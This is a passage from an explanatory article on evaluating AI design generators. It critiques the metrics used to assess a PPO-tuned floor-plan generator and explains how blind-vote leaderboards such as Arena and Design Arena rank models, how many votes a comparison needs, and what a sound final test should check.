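The generator represents a plan as a grid of tokens and generates them in order. On the main task, its prompt is one of 165 categories based on the number of rooms. On a second task, the prompt is a written brief, such as a living room of about 350 square feet with a balcony to the north, and a Llama model writes out the rooms. PPO tunes the generator using the reward model's scores.

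### Three kinds of evidence

The table gives the results for the main task. HouseDiffusion is an earlier diffusion model for floor plans.

| Measure | Before tuning | After tuning | HouseDiffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is closer to the data) | 15.92 | 16.72 | 17.71 |
| Reward model: function | 6.27 | 7.18 | 5.88 |
| Reward model: circulation | 5.91 | 6.53 | 6.13 |
| Reward model: overall | 6.31 | 6.62 | 6.34 |
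| Spread of outside evaluators' marks (standard deviation) | 2.20 | 1.90 | 2.06 |

To calculate FID, a network trained on photographs converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the average $\mu$ and the covariance $\Sigma$ of those features for the generated images ($g$) and the reference data ($d$):

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_g - \mu_d\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g + \Sigma_d - 2(\Sigma_g \Sigma_d)^{1/2}\big)$$

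With a single feature, the FID reduces to $(\mu_g - \mu_d)^2 + (\sigma_g - \sigma_d)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. Suppose this feature matched the quality of a plan, and the reference plans averaged 5 with a standard deviation of 2. A generator that reproduced them perfectly, poor plans included, would get a FID of 0. A generator whose plans averaged 7 with a standard deviation of 1 would get 5, and so would one whose plans averaged 3 with the same standard deviation.

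The reference data contain poor plans, so a generator can move away from the data by improving. In 63% of the 165 categories, the experts' average overall mark was below 5. The share of human plans that are poor may be different, because categories differ in size and the marks include generated plans. Tuning could have raised FID by 0.8 by removing bad plans or by making the generator repeat a few safe layouts, and FID doesn't distinguish between the two.

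PSNR and SSIM, which compare each image with a reference image, also got slightly worse. When the prompt gives only the number of rooms, many different plans are good answers, so similarity to one of them means little. The PSNR values of about 60 decibels are also puzzling. They would mean an average error of 0.1% of the brightness range, making the images nearly identical to their references. Yet when the generator's own tokeniser encodes and redraws a real plan, the result reaches only 24.7 decibels. The researchers presumably calculated the two figures differently.

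The reward model's higher scores show only that PPO succeeded in raising them. The overall score is supposed to combine function and circulation, but it rose by only 0.31, while function rose by 0.91 and circulation by 0.62. Something else that the experts valued may have deteriorated, or the reward model may be less accurate on the overall score. With written briefs, the three scores rose by similar amounts, between 0.13 and 0.22.

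Only the outside evaluators provide independent evidence. Eight doctoral students in architecture and five professional architects, none of whom had marked the training data, rated 150 sets of plans from 1 to 10. They gave the tuned generator the highest average rating and preferred its plans most often. Yin and colleagues don't say whether the evaluators knew which generator had drawn each plan.

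The variance of the marks fell from 4.85 to 3.59 after tuning, which the researchers interpret as a sign that evaluations became more consistent. But this variance combines disagreement about the same plan with differences between plans. If half of the original variance came from differences between plans and tuning halved that part, the total would fall to about 3.6 without any improvement in agreement. Differences between plans could shrink because fewer plans are terrible, which is good, or because the plans look more alike, which may not be. Comparing the marks that different evaluators gave to the same plan would show whether agreement improved.

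### Faults that a program could count

Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their data cover mainly homes. They add that the generator can't yet reliably follow the intricate building codes for complex buildings such as hospitals, and that the experts' marks don't fully capture whether a structure is feasible or how much energy it would use. They present the generator as an aid for early design, with an architect refining its plans.

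Some of the everyday faults are much easier to test. A program could count most of the faults that three architects often pointed out in example plans: kitchens more than twice as long as they were wide, bathrooms that nobody could reach from the living room, and rooms that were too small.

The researchers chose not to control the output with fixed rules, because needs differ between regions and households and strict rules could reduce variety. That is a reasonable argument against using such rules in training, but they would still be useful for evaluation. Counting long, narrow kitchens and unreachable bathrooms before and after tuning would take very little work. Because the generator never trained on those counts, it could not have learned to exploit them.

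### From blind votes to ratings

Marks out of ten depend on how strict each evaluator is. Many evaluations therefore use blind votes, in which a judge sees two designs for the same brief without the generators' names and picks one. As a useful precaution, *TASTE* also gave its designers up to 20 seconds to read the brief before any images appeared.

Six generators make 15 possible pairings, so researchers usually summarise the votes with one rating per generator. Elo ratings, which come from chess, predict the chance that A beats B from their ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$:

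$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of votes, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. After each vote, the winner takes points from the loser, and it takes more when the result was unexpected. If the maximum transfer is 32 points, the winner takes 16 when the two generators had equal ratings.

The result depends on the order of the votes and on the size of the maximum transfer. That suits chess players, whose skills change over a career. But the University of Michigan article *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) points out that AI models don't change between releases and can play many games at once, so the right settings aren't obvious.

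The main voting sites now fit the Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't affect the scores. They then convert the scores to the Elo scale, where a score gap of 1 becomes 174 points.

Like a reward model's scores, these ratings are only relative, so the top generator may only be the least bad. Including human work gives the scale a reference point. Contra Labs' *Frontier Design Benchmark* (2026) does this in blind votes on real client briefs. Human reference designs won 74% of their comparisons and ranked second, behind a system listed only as "Gestalt (stealth)", at 90%, and just ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, at 73%. It's unclear whether voters preferred the human designs to Fable 5.2's, because the confidence intervals overlap.

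### Public voting sites in 2026

The best-known voting site started with text answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports that visitors compared answers from anonymous chat models and cast more than 240,000 votes in the first months. The site, later renamed LMArena and now called Arena, also has a WebDev leaderboard that ranks models on the web apps they build.

In January 2026, LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) covered 34 models and 95,449 votes. By 19 June, Arena (2026) had 391,241 votes on 90 models across all WebDev categories. On 4 December, the HTML category alone had 218,358 votes on 165 models. At that date, Arena ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first with 1,854 points and GPT-6.2 Sol second with 1,836. With an 18-point lead, Astra should win about 53% of votes against Sol. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had 1,684 points, so it should win 27% of votes against Astra. Its median cost per task was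 about a fiftieth of Astra's ($0.11 against $5.46).

Design Arena specialises in visual work. According to its *Methodology*, a visitor enters a prompt, and four anonymous models each produce a design. The visitor then compares the designs two at a time, making up to five choices, until all four are ranked. Every vote counts equally, and a rating is usually preliminary until a model has about 200 comparisons. *Design Arena*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra, puts the site's users at about 5.3 million in August 2026.

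Almost anyone can vote. Arena's *FAQ* describes its voters as a mix of AI enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. Their votes show what visitors to these sites like, which may differ from what a shoe shop's customers or a professional designer would choose. It's also hard to tell why a design won because, as Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* explains, a vote combines how appealing an application is with whether it works as the user intended.

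Arena counts only votes cast before the models' names appear, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the ranking code public. Arena can also add features of an answer's style to the Bradley–Terry model to estimate how much they influenced the votes. Correcting for style is difficult with web pages, because style is part of what people are supposed to judge.

Developers can also gain an advantage by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that companies had privately tested models on Arena and reported scores selectively. It also found that developers of proprietary models had more access to Arena's data than open-source developers did, which made it easier for them to tune models to the site. If a company tests ten equally good variants, each with a margin of error of 17 points, and publishes only the highest score, luck adds about 13 points to that score on average.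 Arena still lets companies test unreleased variants under codenames. A company could avoid inflating its score this way by scoring the chosen variant only on votes collected after the choice.

Finally, the sites earn money from the companies they rank. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* that Arena's paid evaluations had reached $100 million in annualised revenue. Sacra estimates $60 million for Design Arena and warns that its dependence on AI labs could undermine trust. This conflict of interest is a good reason for a team to run its own test, though it doesn't show that anyone has altered a ranking.

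### How many votes are enough?

When two generators are about equally good, the margin of error on a win rate from $n$ independent votes is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{n}} = \frac{0.98}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Wu and colleagues collected 405 votes on six versions of their screen generator, or 27 for each of the 15 pairings. With 27 votes, the margin of error on a win rate is about ±19 percentage points, so a version that won 60% of its votes against another could easily be the worse of the two. Each version appeared in 135 votes across all its pairings, so the margin on its average win rate is about ±8 points. The ratings use all 135 votes because results against shared opponents also help to compare two versions.

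The same formula gives the margin in rating points, at about seven points for each percentage point.

| Votes on one generator | Margin on win rate | Margin in rating points | Margin published by LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| 135 (Apple) | ±8.4 points | ±59 | – |
| 200 (Design Arena's usual threshold) | ±6.9 points | ±48 | – |
| 1,647 | ±2.4 points | ±17 | ±17 |
| 5,730 | ±1.3 points | ±9 | ±10 |
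| 11,612 | ±0.9 points | ±6 | ±8 |

Margins of error shrink slowly as votes accumulate. LMArena's published margin halved only when the number of votes rose about sevenfold. Astra and Sol would each need roughly 4,000 votes for Astra's 18-point lead to exceed the margin of error.

A team that compares only a tuned and an untuned generator can instead start by choosing the smallest improvement it wants to detect. This table gives the number of votes needed for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

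| True win rate of the tuned generator | Lead in rating points | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | about 780 |
| 60% | 70 | about 190 |
| 65% | 108 | about 85 |
| 75% | 191 | about 29 |

*TASTE* paid its designers about $90 an hour, which works out to roughly 60 cents per comparison based on their total hours. At that rate, even 780 votes would cost only about $470.

All these figures assume independent votes, but one judge's votes share that judge's taste. If each judge casts $m$ votes and the correlation between them is $\rho$, then $n$ votes are worth only

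$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Six people cast the 135 votes on each Apple version, about 22 each. If votes from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, an illustrative value, the 135 votes would be equivalent to about 65 independent ones, and the margin would grow from ±8 to ±12 points. Adding judges therefore narrows the margin more than asking the same six for more votes.

Having few briefs limits a comparison in the same way. Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega (2025) compared ten website-building tools in UI-Bench. Each tool built one site for each of 30 briefs, and the study collected more than 4,000 expert judgements of the resulting 300 sites. These judgements rank those sites precisely, but a tool that was lucky on a few briefs could rank differently on new ones.

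### A checklist for the final test

The table lists the checks a team should make, and whether the floor-plan and Apple studies made them.

| Check | Floor plans | Apple's screens |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh judges, who neither supplied training feedback nor built the system | yes, 13 people | no, six members of the research team |
| Briefs absent from training | no on the main task, which reused the 165 categories | yes, 210 new descriptions, some perhaps similar to old ones |
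| Comparison with supervised fine-tuning on the best examples | no | no |
| A direct measure of function | no, only marks and scores | no, only screenshots |
| A measure of variety | no | no |
| A test in actual use | no | no |

The missing comparison with supervised fine-tuning matters most for deciding whether reinforcement learning was worth the effort. Yin and colleagues could have continued training the generator on the highest-rated plans they already had, then asked the same 13 evaluators to compare the result with the PPO version. When Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison on mobile layouts, the two methods had almost the same FID.

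To measure variety, a team could generate ten plans for the same category and count how many arrange the rooms differently, for example by checking which rooms share a door. The count would also help explain the rise in FID and the smaller spread of marks.

There is little evidence on whether the designs people prefer also serve their users better. Supervised fine-tuning made the pages from Xiao and colleagues' smaller generator look better but work slightly less well. Both appearance and function improved when Li and colleagues trained generators on problems found in recordings of people using websites, although an automated agent performed the test tasks. Many of the designers in Wu and colleagues' study said that at work they also use feedback from usability studies and data on how people use a product. The researchers say their method would need changes before it could learn from such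 material.

For the checkout screen, a direct test would send shoppers at random to a page from the tuned or the untuned generator and count completed orders. If 60% normally complete their order, detecting a rise to 63% would take about 4,100 shoppers per generator. The test should also include pages for many shops, because one page from each generator is weak evidence of how the generators compare overall.

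Nobody can live in 150 trial homes to judge them, so floor plans need an indirect measure of quality. One option is to measure how long an architect takes to turn each generated plan into one they would show a client. Architects work at different speeds, so each should correct plans from both generators, without knowing which generator produced each plan.
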